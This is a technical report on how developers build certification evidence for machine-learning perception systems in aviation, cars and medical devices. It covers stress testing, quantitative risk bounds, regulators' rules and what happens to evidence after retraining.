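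Excluding a condition from a system's approval requires no new model, but it does require evidence that the system will stop operating when that condition occurs. In *AMLAS*, a pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The evidence therefore has to cover the light sensor, the threshold and the driver's response. Suppose the excluded conditions make up 1% of driving, and the handover works 95% of the time. The car then still drives itself in excluded conditions 0.05% of the time, and the developers have no tests showing that it is safe there.

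Unlike an exclusion, a guard still requires the system to handle the conditions. Besides the two rates in the table, the developers need evidence about the harm from false alarms and about any causes of failure that the monitor and the model share.

Accepting a failure is reasonable when it is rare or mild. For example, if a failure occurs only in dust storms, which affect 1 taxi run in 100,000, and 1 in 10 of those runs ends in harm, the risk is 1 in a million per run. Ten such failures would add up to a risk of 1 in 100,000, so whether one is tolerable depends on the risk limit for the whole system and how much of that limit other accepted failures already take up.

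### A worked example: the runway crossing

Suppose a company wants approval for a system like TaxiNet on the runway that Fremont and colleagues tested. Its top claim is that during the day, the aircraft stays within 1.5 m of the centreline with at most some stated failure probability. The argument could rest on five smaller claims:

- **Requirement:** an aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline is safe.
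- **Perception:** the network's estimates are accurate enough everywhere in the operating domain.
- **Control:** given accurate estimates, the controller keeps the aircraft within 1.5 m.
- **Use:** the aircraft operates only in that domain.
- **Simulator:** simulated runs fail when real ones would.

When the original system started near the crossing, it typically strayed about 30 m from the centreline. This defeats the perception claim and therefore the top claim. It does not defeat the control claim, because every failed run passed once the controller received the aircraft's true position.

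To resolve the failure by correcting it, the company would have to show that a new network gets through the crossing. The published retraining does not show this, because even the network trained on extra images of the crossing typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. To claim fewer than one failure per 1,000 passes through the crossing, the company would need about 3,000 random passes without a failure, according to the 3/*n* bound. It would also have to test the rest of the runway, where the network trained on the extra images did worse than others.

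The company could instead exclude the crossing by having a pilot take over well before it. The crossing is on the airport map, so a satellite receiver could trigger the handover. But this would leave too many other failures. The stretch where the system veered off contains only about 7.5% of the starting positions. Even if every run from that stretch failed, at least 40% of the remaining runs would still fail with the original network, and at least 7% with the best retrained network.

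A guard might steer through the crossing by other means, such as using motion sensors to hold the aircraft's last known course. The evidence would have to show how far the aircraft drifts before the markings reappear. Stopping before the crossing would avoid the drift but create a new hazard by leaving the aircraft standing on a runway. The monitor that Torfah and colleagues built for TaxiNet responded mainly to clear afternoons and skid marks, so its results don't show whether a guard would work at the crossing.

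The original network's failure cannot be accepted. An aircraft that taxis the full length of the runway passes the crossing every time, so the conditions for the failure are not rare, and leaving the runway is a serious failure.

These published results could not have justified approving the prototype, however the company chose to handle the crossing. The best network still failed in 14% of runs. Boeing's requirement set a distance but no acceptable failure probability, so the study had no limit to judge the 14% against. All the runs were in a flight simulator, so the simulator claim has no support. The study set out to demonstrate testing tools on an experimental system and did not seek approval for it, so none of this is a criticism of the study.

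### Certification credit for adaptive stress testing

Developers get certification credit for an activity when an authority accepts it as meeting one of the authority's objectives. For airborne software, most of these objectives come from the guidance document DO-178C. According to Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, the central rule of DO-178C is that developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check the code and the results of those tests.

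In requirements-based testing, engineers derive each test from a requirement. If a requirement limits the bank angle to 25 degrees, an engineer writes a test that commands 30 degrees and checks that the software stops at 25. Such tests can miss a danger that no requirement mentions. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* describes DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, as being about correctness rather than safety. Safety analysis ends once engineers have set the requirements for each subsystem, and after that the software only has to meet them.

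Adaptive stress testing starts from a failure and searches for the most likely path to it. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied it to conventional software, the trajectory predictor in a commercial flight management system that was still in development.

Several of the same researchers then examined how a manufacturer could use the method in certified projects, including where it belongs in software development, which objectives it meets and which parts of it don't fit. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021) argue for using it on the integrated system, because components that behave safely on their own can interact dangerously. They conclude that it is useful for locating errors and "appears to align" with DO-178C. This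 is a cautious judgement by engineers who developed and used the method, not a decision by an authority to grant credit.

They reached the same conclusion about the Overarching Properties, a more general approach to approval that Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. Under this approach, developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. A stress test could cast doubt on any of these claims. For example, if two aircraft collide in a test even though the software met its requirements, the fault lies in the defined behaviour.

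If a stress test in a DO-178C project finds a failure that violates an existing requirement, the developers fix the code and add a test for that requirement. If the failure is dangerous but violates no requirement, the requirements have a gap, and the developers have to return to the safety analysis. Stress tests add to the ordinary tests but can't replace them, because a search that finds no failures doesn't show that the software meets each requirement. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes stress testing as one of several approaches used to validate the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

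Neural networks break traceability for a different reason. Durand and colleagues point out that a network can have millions of learned parameters, and no one can say which of them implements a given requirement. They propose treating the network as a black box and judging it by its measured performance. Developers would then have to trace the exact version of the model and the data used to test it.

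Credit also depends on how far the developers rely on the search program. Tool qualification means showing that a development or verification tool is trustworthy enough for its purpose. Developers need it when they use a tool to replace or automate a required activity and don't check its output by other means. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) says that industry wanted the revision to include clearer rules on the credit for qualified tools, among other improvements.

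An engineer can replay any failure that a stress-testing tool reports, so a bug that caused a false report would only waste time. A result of no failures is harder to check, because a bug might, for example, have kept the tool from ever testing in rain. Developers who want to drop other tests because the tool found no failures would therefore need a much stronger case. Even qualifying the tool would show only that it searches as specified, not that such a search would find the remaining failures.

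### Putting numbers into the argument

In a qualitative argument, developers explain why their methods should have produced a safe system. They might show that they analysed every known hazard, looked for failures in each part of the operating domain and dealt with every one they found. A common standard for such arguments is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires developers to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would be out of proportion to their cost. In a quantitative argument, developers instead calculate the probability of failure and compare it with a limit.

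Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, recommend using both the calculation and the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) argument. If the limit is easy to meet, the calculation alone would let developers leave in faults that they could remove with little effort. The ALARP argument alone doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

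Their contribution is to the calculation, which often includes only test failures. They add how often people use the system outside its operating domain, how many failures the system detects while running, and how many test labels are wrong. Let *f* be the upper bound on the failure rate in tests, *ℓ* the share of wrong labels, *d* the share of failures the system detects, *o* the share of use outside the operating domain, and *e* the share of that use the system detects. Then:

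$$P_{\text{unsafe}} \le (f+\ell)(1-o)(1-d) + o(1-e)$$

The published formula leaves out a product of small terms, but this makes no practical difference here. The result is an upper bound because it is based on the pessimistic assumptions that the model always fails outside its operating domain and that every wrong label hides a failure.

Kläs and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The limit is 2 signs per 1,000 missed without a warning, with 99.99% confidence. If the developers test 100,000 images of stop signs and consider only test failures, the network may miss at most 148. The table shows how the highest permitted value of *f* changes as the developers take more into account.

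| What the calculation includes | All labels correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test failures only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also use outside the operating domain (0.05%) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also detection of the network's failures (30%) | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also detection of cars outside Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In the example, the monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but the calculation uses only 30%, the lower bound at 99.99% confidence. Satellite positioning directly locates cars that cross the border. Kläs and colleagues also recommend detectors of unfamiliar images, but they count no benefit from them in the calculation because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the operating domain.

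Wrong labels have the largest effect. With one label in 1,000 wrong, the network may miss at most 63 signs instead of 148 in the simplest version. A company close to the limit might therefore gain more from checking its labels than from improving the network. The figures are invented, though, and Kläs and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a real system.

Durand and colleagues built their argument around a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. In their illustrative hazard analysis, the network must not miss the runway more than once in 10,000 approaches. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and used Bayesian safety validation, the search method that Moss and Kochenderfer had tested on a runway detector. They deliberately stopped the search after 33 rounds to show what a developer could do with a bad result. The estimated failure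 probability was 0.0058, 58 times the limit.

One option is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which Durand and colleagues say could meet the limit. Under their assumed distribution of distances, this excludes about 18% of situations, and in those the aircraft would have to rely on other guidance. Another option is to improve the network where the search found failures. Either way, the search also supplies a few test points that a real aircraft could fly to check the simulator.

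The search result can't be compared directly with the limit, because the search estimated how often the detector fails at a single point in an approach, while the limit applies to a whole approach with many images. The developers would still have to say how many missed images make a failed approach and how strongly the misses cluster.

The 3,488 real images kept for certification can't fill that gap because they come from only nine flights. Even if each flight included one approach and none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per approach would be about 28%. The quantitative claim therefore depends almost entirely on the simulator.

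### Objections to these arguments

Assurance cases are prone to confirmation bias because the people who write them usually want the system approved. They tend to look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. Stress tests and defeaters counter this by requiring someone to look for reasons why the claim might be false. They do so more effectively when the people who search for failures aren't responsible for the project's schedule. Developers who write the defeaters themselves can record a hundred easy ones and close them all. An assessor can check how the developers closed the failures. If they dismissed 40 out of 50 as simulator faults, the assessor should pick several and have them replayed.

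A result such as "below 0.2% with 99.99% confidence" sounds more precise than it is when it depends on a guess. In the stop-sign example, experts must help estimate how often the car will leave its operating domain. If 0.05% of cases fall outside the domain, the permitted test failure rate is 0.15%, assuming correct labels and no runtime detection of those cases. If the share is really 0.2%, it uses up the whole limit, and even a perfect network could not meet it. Burton notes a related problem. Nobody knows the exact mix of situations a car will meet, so the failure rate measured in tests is only a proxy for the real one.

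Kläs and colleagues reply that leaving a factor out of the calculation is worse, because it can lead developers to overestimate safety. Ignoring use outside the operating domain, for example, amounts to assuming it never happens. This is a strong reason to include uncertain factors, but it does not justify reporting a single figure. Developers should also show how the result changes when their guesses change. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence a learned component needs but do not specify how much is enough.

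A company that designs its own tests can avoid conditions in which it expects its network to fail, or train the network on the tests until it passes. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team hold back some images from every new batch of data and never show them to the developers. If the network fails on these images, the team may describe the general type of failure, such as poor detection at long range, but may not hand over the images for retraining. The team also keeps all images of one landing together, so that near-copies of the test images don't end up in the training set.

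This prevents direct copying, but the developers still learn something from every result. Suppose an unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing a certification test by luck. If the company submits ten such networks and their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The certification team can counter this by using new test data for each attempt and reporting every attempt, including failures, to the assessor.

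## What do regulators and standards accept in aviation, road vehicles and medicine?

Regulators in all three fields accept reports of failures found in tests, and of what developers did about them, as part of the evidence for a system. As of October 2026, their main documents don't require a particular method of searching for failures or treat a search that finds nothing as proof of safety.

The documents differ in legal force. Companies must follow laws. An accepted means of compliance is one way of meeting the law that an authority has agreed to in advance, and a company may propose another. A voluntary standard becomes binding only if a law or contract refers to it. A proposal has no legal force, although companies often prepare for one.

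### Why DO-178C does not fit learned functions

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as a means of compliance for airborne software. Under the standard, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that has no requirement, because it might do something unintended.

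This check doesn't work for a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from its learned weights rather than its code. Nearly the same program could run TaxiNet or a network that recognises faces, and no engineer could have removed TaxiNet's sensitivity to shadows by deleting lines of code.

Meeting DO-178C's coverage rules also provides little evidence that a neural network has been tested thoroughly. For the most critical software, the tests must run every statement, take every decision both ways and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome. If the tests never reach part of a conventional program, either a test is missing or the code isn't needed. But processing a single image runs almost every line of a network's program. TaxiNet could reach nearly full coverage with one image from a cloudy midday and still fail on clear afternoons.

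Requirements are also difficult to write, because nobody can specify how a centreline looks in every possible image. The training images therefore partly serve as the requirement, but DO-178C has no objectives for choosing or labelling them. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the engineering standards body SAE International, examines why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify machine-learning systems.

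Developers can still apply DO-178C to the conventional software around the network and to the program that runs the network. This shows that the aircraft's computer calculates the network's outputs correctly from its weights, but not that those weights make the network perform well.

### What EASA asks for

An EASA concept paper gives guidance for machine learning at two levels of automation, where the system either assists a person (Level 1) or works with a person as a team (Level 2). It wouldn't cover a system that taxied an aircraft without human oversight. The guidance is non-binding, so meeting its objectives doesn't guarantee approval.

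Its robustness provisions call for developers to verify the trained model under adverse conditions, and to verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. They do not specify how to find those conditions. Developers could use adaptive stress testing or an expert-written list of bad weather conditions.

The paper distinguishes edge cases, in which one condition has a rare value, from corner cases, in which at least two conditions have rare values at once. If heavy rain occurs in 1% of operation and dusk in 2%, and the two are independent, they coincide in 0.02%. A random test set of 5,000 images would contain one such image on average. Developers therefore need to look for corner cases deliberately to draw any conclusions about them.

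The data objectives require developers to show that their images are correctly labelled and represent the operating domain. In the retraining experiment that concentrated on the runway crossing, half of the images came from a fifth of the runway. A developer who retrained on failures this way would have to justify that mix.

The paper also covers two kinds of monitoring. A runtime monitor should check that the system's inputs stay within the operating domain and its outputs within set limits. Developers should decide in advance which data to record in service and which values would show that their design assumptions no longer hold.

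EASA's next step was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment dated 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It proposes a general framework of detailed specifications, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. A second proposal, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, was planned for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

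The proposal draws on the concept paper. EASA's slides comparing the two mark some objectives to keep unchanged and others to move elsewhere. The slides also quote the AI Act's requirement that developers examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. TaxiNet is a closed-loop system of this kind, because each steering command changes the next image.

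### The unpublished SAE and EUROCAE standard, and the FAA's position

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It could eventually fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. The joint committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its target for publication was then June 2026, according to its slides from that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

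The draft covers models that are trained before installation and do not keep learning in flight. Developers would define the component's operating domain, set data requirements, and verify the model before and after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. The exact requirements for robustness, rare conditions, corrected data and monitoring can still change before publication. Once published, the standard would be voluntary until the FAA or EASA recognised it as a means of compliance.

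The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the agency's position and plan, but it is not a means of compliance. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA favours starting with low-risk applications, gaining experience, and relying on industry standards where possible. The roadmap sets no pass marks for robustness tests, no required set of edge cases and no rules for correcting training data.

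Until the FAA accepts a general standard, it can agree on special requirements with each applicant. In one such project, Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector supplemented certification work on a cargo aircraft. One company may get credit for such evidence, but another can't assume it will get the same credit for a different system.

### How ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios

In road vehicles, the older safety standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448, a voluntary standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sunlight.

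ISO (2022) divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For a car, they might contain the following:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car in dry weather, tested many times | Missing pedestrians in low sunlight, found but not fixed |
| Unknown | An unusual trailer that the car would handle well | A reflective truck that the detector would miss |

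When a search finds a failure, the scenario moves from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous. Developers can then fix the cause, which makes the scenario known and not hazardous, or exclude the scenario from the operating domain. A passing run moves a scenario from unknown and not hazardous to known and not hazardous, but only for the conditions it covers. Retraining can make a scenario hazardous again.

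Finding a failure doesn't by itself reduce risk. Suppose known hazards cause 10 accidents per million hours and unknown ones cause another 10. If a search reveals half of the unknown risk, known hazards now account for 15 accidents and unknown ones for 5, but the total is still 20. If fixes then prevent 12 of the 15, the total falls to 8.

In practice, developers can't measure the unknown part this directly. To follow the standard, they evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately and show that the remaining risk is acceptable in both groups. A directed search is well suited to finding scenarios to add to the known group, but developers need random tests that represent real use to bound the risk from unknown scenarios.

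### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to components that use machine learning. It is a voluntary, publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It treats a dataset much like an engineered part, with its own requirements, checks and maintenance. If a failure search shows that a detector misses people in wheelchairs, the developers would check whether the data requirements omitted wheelchairs or the collected data failed to meet them. If the requirements omitted wheelchairs, the developers would need to revise them as well as collect more data.

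UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case (much of the car industry's term for an assurance case) and an assessment by people independent of the developers. It lists many topics that the safety case must address or justify leaving out, including rare events, sensor limits and faults in training data. It doesn't set a required number of tests or an acceptable crash rate.

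It also calls for indicators that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For example, if one claim is that the detector loses a pedestrian for more than half a second at most once in 10,000 encounters, the company would measure that rate on the road. A stress test can help choose the indicators, because it shows which errors lead to collisions.

### European law on driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is an EU law that sets out how manufacturers obtain type-approval for the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. Type-approval is an authority's approval of a vehicle model before sale.

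The regulation classifies scenarios as nominal, critical or failure, where "failure" means a fault within the system. Manufacturers have to generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and document how they did it. They can start from extreme versions of ordinary traffic or from a hazard analysis. The values they choose "shouldn’t be limited to values already observed in documented data bases", according to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. For example, if no pedestrian in the recorded data moved faster than 2 m/s, the manufacturer should still consider one who runs.

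This comes close to requiring a search for failures, though a manufacturer could meet it by testing a fixed grid of extreme values, without a search algorithm.

The regulation requires that an automated vehicle not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers but hits twice as many cyclists at night would meet the overall requirement but not the per-scenario one. The per-scenario requirement guards against retraining that lowers average risk but raises it in a rare situation. Showing that a vehicle meets it also takes far more evidence. To support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 in each of 50 scenarios, a manufacturer would need about 150,000 random runs without a failure, and it would still have to know how often human drivers crash in each scenario.

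The approval authority spot-checks the argument and the test plan. It also has selected functions tested on a track, observes the vehicle in real traffic, and examines difficult cases such as objects that are hard to detect. Testers feed false signals into individual units to check the response to faults. These tests are too few to estimate the rate of rare failures, so the authority depends on the manufacturer for the broad search for failures.

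Much of the manufacturer's safety analysis stays confidential. The manufacturer keeps this material but must let the authority inspect it, so the authority can see failed stress tests that the public usually can't. The manufacturer must keep the material for ten years after production ends.

ISO 21448 enters this law indirectly. Assessors must be competent in its earlier edition, ISO/PAS 21448, even though the standard itself is voluntary.

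### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation No. 185, a draft awaiting final adoption as of October 2026, would set common approval rules for automated driving in the countries that accept it. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the text at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

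Under the proposed UN regulation on automated driving systems, manufacturers would have to use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

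According to passages quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers must describe how they generate nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and use "appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space". They must also state which metrics and targets they used to judge whether the tests cover the operating domain and its boundaries. Assessors then consider the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests.

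A guided search would be one such technique, though random or evenly spread sampling also explores the space. A manufacturer that used only scripted scenarios might have trouble defending its choice. Real-world trials are one of the three types of test the regulation calls for, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence. A manufacturer that meets its coverage target still needs separate evidence about how often the car fails.

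Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal on how to explain the rule, listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let them use the safety case's claims to help choose scenarios. If the safety case claims that a car handles low sunlight, for example, an assessor could test that. They could use simulation if the scenario is within the simulator's capabilities. The quality of these tests matters beyond one country because countries in the agreement recognise each other's approvals.

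Many details of the rules still depend on interpretation. A guidance document listed for the November 2026 session of WP.29 covers what evidence manufacturers should supply and how authorities can apply the rules consistently (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### When a regulator trusts a simulator

Stress tests of vehicles rely on simulators, so the value of most results depends on the rules for simulator evidence. The European regulation requires manufacturers to state what their simulator can be used for, show that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and compare its results with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation requires.

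A separate part of the regulation sets out how to assess a simulator's credibility. Assessors look at who built and maintains it, where its data came from, whether the software calculates correctly, how well it matches reality and how uncertain its results are. United Nations rules for driver-assistance systems, where the driver remains responsible, also have an annex on simulator credibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, an amendment on fully automated driving proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

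It makes sense to judge a simulator's validity scenario by scenario. In the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the same simulator was too easy for one driving system and too hard for another on the same track, so a general claim that it was realistic would have been useless for assessing either system.

The test-track comparison by Fremont and colleagues shows how narrow such evidence can be. It applies only to a car turning right at one junction in weather like that of the test, so it couldn't support a claim about rain, cyclists or high speeds, however many simulations the manufacturer ran.

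The credibility principles require the manufacturer to propose and defend a criterion for how closely a simulator must match reality, rather than setting one figure for all simulators. The criterion can therefore vary with the simulator's purpose, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulator.

### The United States approach to road vehicles

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and there is no federal type-approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls once the vehicles are on the road. NHTSA has examined how 81 of these standards could apply to automated vehicles, many of which have no conventional controls. Those standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and they don't require a manufacturer to search for failures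 in its driving software before sale.

The UN text could change this only through domestic rules. The United States belongs to a different UN agreement, under which countries write global technical regulations and then consider adopting them at home. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on a draft global technical regulation for automated driving, including its technical merit and its effect on innovation. The draft calls for a safety case, an account of the test environment and monitoring after deployment. A country that decides it can't adopt such a regulation has to notify WP.29 and explain why.

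Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) sought a three-year extension of this data collection, with streamlined reports focused on safety-critical information. The reports show some failures that earlier tests missed, but not how a company searched for failures before release or which ones it decided to accept.

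### What the FDA asks about medical devices

Medical regulators usually ask whether a device works for all the patients, and with all the equipment, it is meant for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical software before sale. Depending on the device, the company must show either that the device is safe and effective or that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market.

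The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies report performance separately for relevant groups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and races, and for different clinical sites and imaging equipment. Companies can meet the legal requirements another way because FDA guidance is not law, but the FDA can ask for missing results before it decides whether to authorize a device.

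Results by subgroup can reveal failures that don't show in the average. Suppose a device detects an eye disease in 90% of 1,000 patients who have it. Of the 1,000, 50 also have another eye condition, and the device detects the disease in only 30 of those (60%), compared with almost 92% of the other 950. Because the subgroup is small, its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 74%. A company that expects a weakness in a subgroup therefore has to recruit more of those patients than a typical sample would contain.

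The FDA's guidance on clinical studies of software that detects abnormalities in radiology images uses the term "stress testing" for adding cases that doctors find difficult, as long as they come from the patients for whom the device is intended. People select these cases from real images, and no algorithm searches for inputs on which the software fails. The cases that are difficult for the software may differ from those that are difficult for doctors, so this method can miss weaknesses peculiar to a network. As with a directed search, the results don't estimate performance in ordinary practice, because hard cases are overrepresented.

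A medical device may also need a runtime monitor, such as a check that rejects blurred images. The company should test this monitor like any other safety function. If the monitor rejects the images of 20% of patients in one group and 2% in another, accuracy on the accepted images could look the same for both groups even though the device is much less useful to the first.

### The sectors compared

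The table describes the position in October 2026. The monitor column leaves out duties to collect data after release.

| Sector | Is a search for failures required? | Must results be disclosed? | Is a monitor expected? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Europe and US | No general rule for learned functions; EASA's non-binding guidance asks for tests under adverse conditions | To the authority as part of an application; usually not to the public | Yes in EASA's guidance; otherwise decided for each project | EASA or the FAA |
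| Road vehicles, European law | Critical scenarios required, no set search method | To the authority, partly by inspection; usually not to the public | The vehicle must respond safely to faults and the limits of its domain | National approval authority and its technical service |
| Road vehicles, US federal rules | No | Certain crashes only | No general requirement | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA afterwards |
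| Medical devices, US | No directed search; tests on relevant groups and conditions expected | To the FDA; summaries of many decisions are public | Depends on the device and its risks | The FDA |

In public approval records, no authority appears to cite a directed search for failures in a neural network as a reason for its decision. The closest case in aviation is ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. RTCA, the American body behind DO-178C, issued a standard for the large-aircraft version in 2018. However, ACAS X has no learned weights to assess, because it looks up its advice in tables calculated in advance by optimisation.

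Waymo operates driverless taxis under permits from California. In 2022 its engineers published a comparison of their software with a model of an attentive human driver in simulated scenarios that could lead to collisions. The comparison is the company's own account of its tests and doesn't show how much weight any authority gave them.

The FDA's public record is more detailed about ordinary performance. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary-care sites, the system correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. It also checks the quality of each image and prompts for another if it is unsuitable. The study measured how well the system worked in the clinics where doctors would use it, which a search for failures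 can't do, but it was not designed to find the rare images that would make the network fail.

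## What happens to the evidence when the model or its surroundings change?

Test results describe the version developers tested, under the conditions they used. Retraining can change all of a network's weights at once, so the new system may behave differently on any input, including those the old one handled well. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, developers can't assume that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change.

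### What 95 passes out of 100 show

Suppose a search finds 100 failures, the developers retrain the network on all of them, and 95 now pass. This doesn't show that the failure rate fell by 95%, or at all, because the network was retrained on the same cases used to test it.

Suppose the old version failed in 100 of every 100,000 real runs (the figures are invented). Forty of these failures were of types in the suite, and the other 60 were of types the search never found. The new version, retrained on the suite, passes 95% of it but only 70% of new cases of the same types, so 12 of the 40 failures remain. If retraining also causes 10 new failures elsewhere, the total is 12 + 60 + 10 = 82, a reduction of 18%. If it causes 30, the total is 102 and the system is slightly less safe than before, even though its pass rate on the suite is the same 95%.

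The number of cases can also be misleading. If 80 of the 100 failures are variations on one shadow problem, a single repair makes all 80 pass.

Some cases that the old version failed might have passed on a rerun without any retraining, because results vary from run to run in many simulations and all track tests. If the old version fails each case only half the time, it would pass about half of them on a rerun. Developers should therefore run both the old and retrained versions several times on each case.

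The 100 cases are still useful as regression tests. If one of them fails again after a later update, the developers know that the update has undone a repair.

### Testing whether the failure rate fell

Failures are independent tests of a retrained model only if the developers kept them out of training. Developers can withhold a few cases of each type to test whether a repair extends to new cases of that type. They can also withhold whole types to test whether the new version copes with problems it didn't train on, but this leaves known dangers unrepaired. If they later train a final version on all the cases, the earlier results apply to a different network. Withholding whole types is therefore better for judging the retraining method than for approving the final version.

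The final version needs a fresh search with the same budget as the original, because a shorter search would make the new version look better. If the original search found 100 failures in 10,000 simulations and the new one finds 15, failures have become harder for that algorithm to find, but such counts are not failure rates. A single search may do well by chance or get stuck, so the developers should repeat it on both versions from several starting points.

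To find regressions in ordinary conditions, developers can run both versions under the same randomly drawn conditions. Suppose the old version fails 30 of 10,000 runs and the new one fails 27, with 12 failures becoming passes and 9 passes becoming failures. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 would occur about two times in three, so the test provides no real evidence of improvement. The nine new failures are still worth examining one by one, because the totals don't show them.

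### Using the same test set again and again

A test set that developers never train on can still lose its independence if they use it to choose between versions. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 400 cases, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. Each version fails 20 cases on average, but some do better by luck. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 fails only about 12, or 3%. The developers would pick that version and report 3%, although it is no safer than the others.

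Reusing a test set does not always bias the results much. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder rather than to repeated use of the old ones.

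Developers are probably more likely to overfit to a suite of 100 failures than to a benchmark with 50,000 images, because the suite is small and they study each case in detail. The safest remedy is to test the chosen version once on new data. If that is too expensive, developers can at least report how many versions they tried.

### Carrying old evidence forward

With conventional software, engineers can often trace a change to a few functions and repeat only the tests that depend on them. Retraining doesn't leave such a trail inside the network, but developers can still use the boundaries between components. For a taxiing system like TaxiNet, they might sort the evidence as follows:

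| Evidence from before retraining | What it is worth afterwards |
|---|---|
| Tests of the controller with the aircraft's true position | Still valid if the controller and operating domain are unchanged |
| Comparison of the simulator with reality | Partly valid, though the new network may react to rendering flaws that the old one ignored |
| Table of the network's errors | Out of date |
| Detection rate of a monitor trained on the old network's failures | Out of date, because the new network may fail elsewhere |
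| Failure-free operation of the whole system | Valid for the old version only, unless the developers can show that the new one behaves alike |

One way to support that last argument is to compare the two versions directly. The new version can fail in a situation only if the old one also failed there or if the two behaved differently. Therefore:

$$P_{\text{new}} \le P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{differ}}$$

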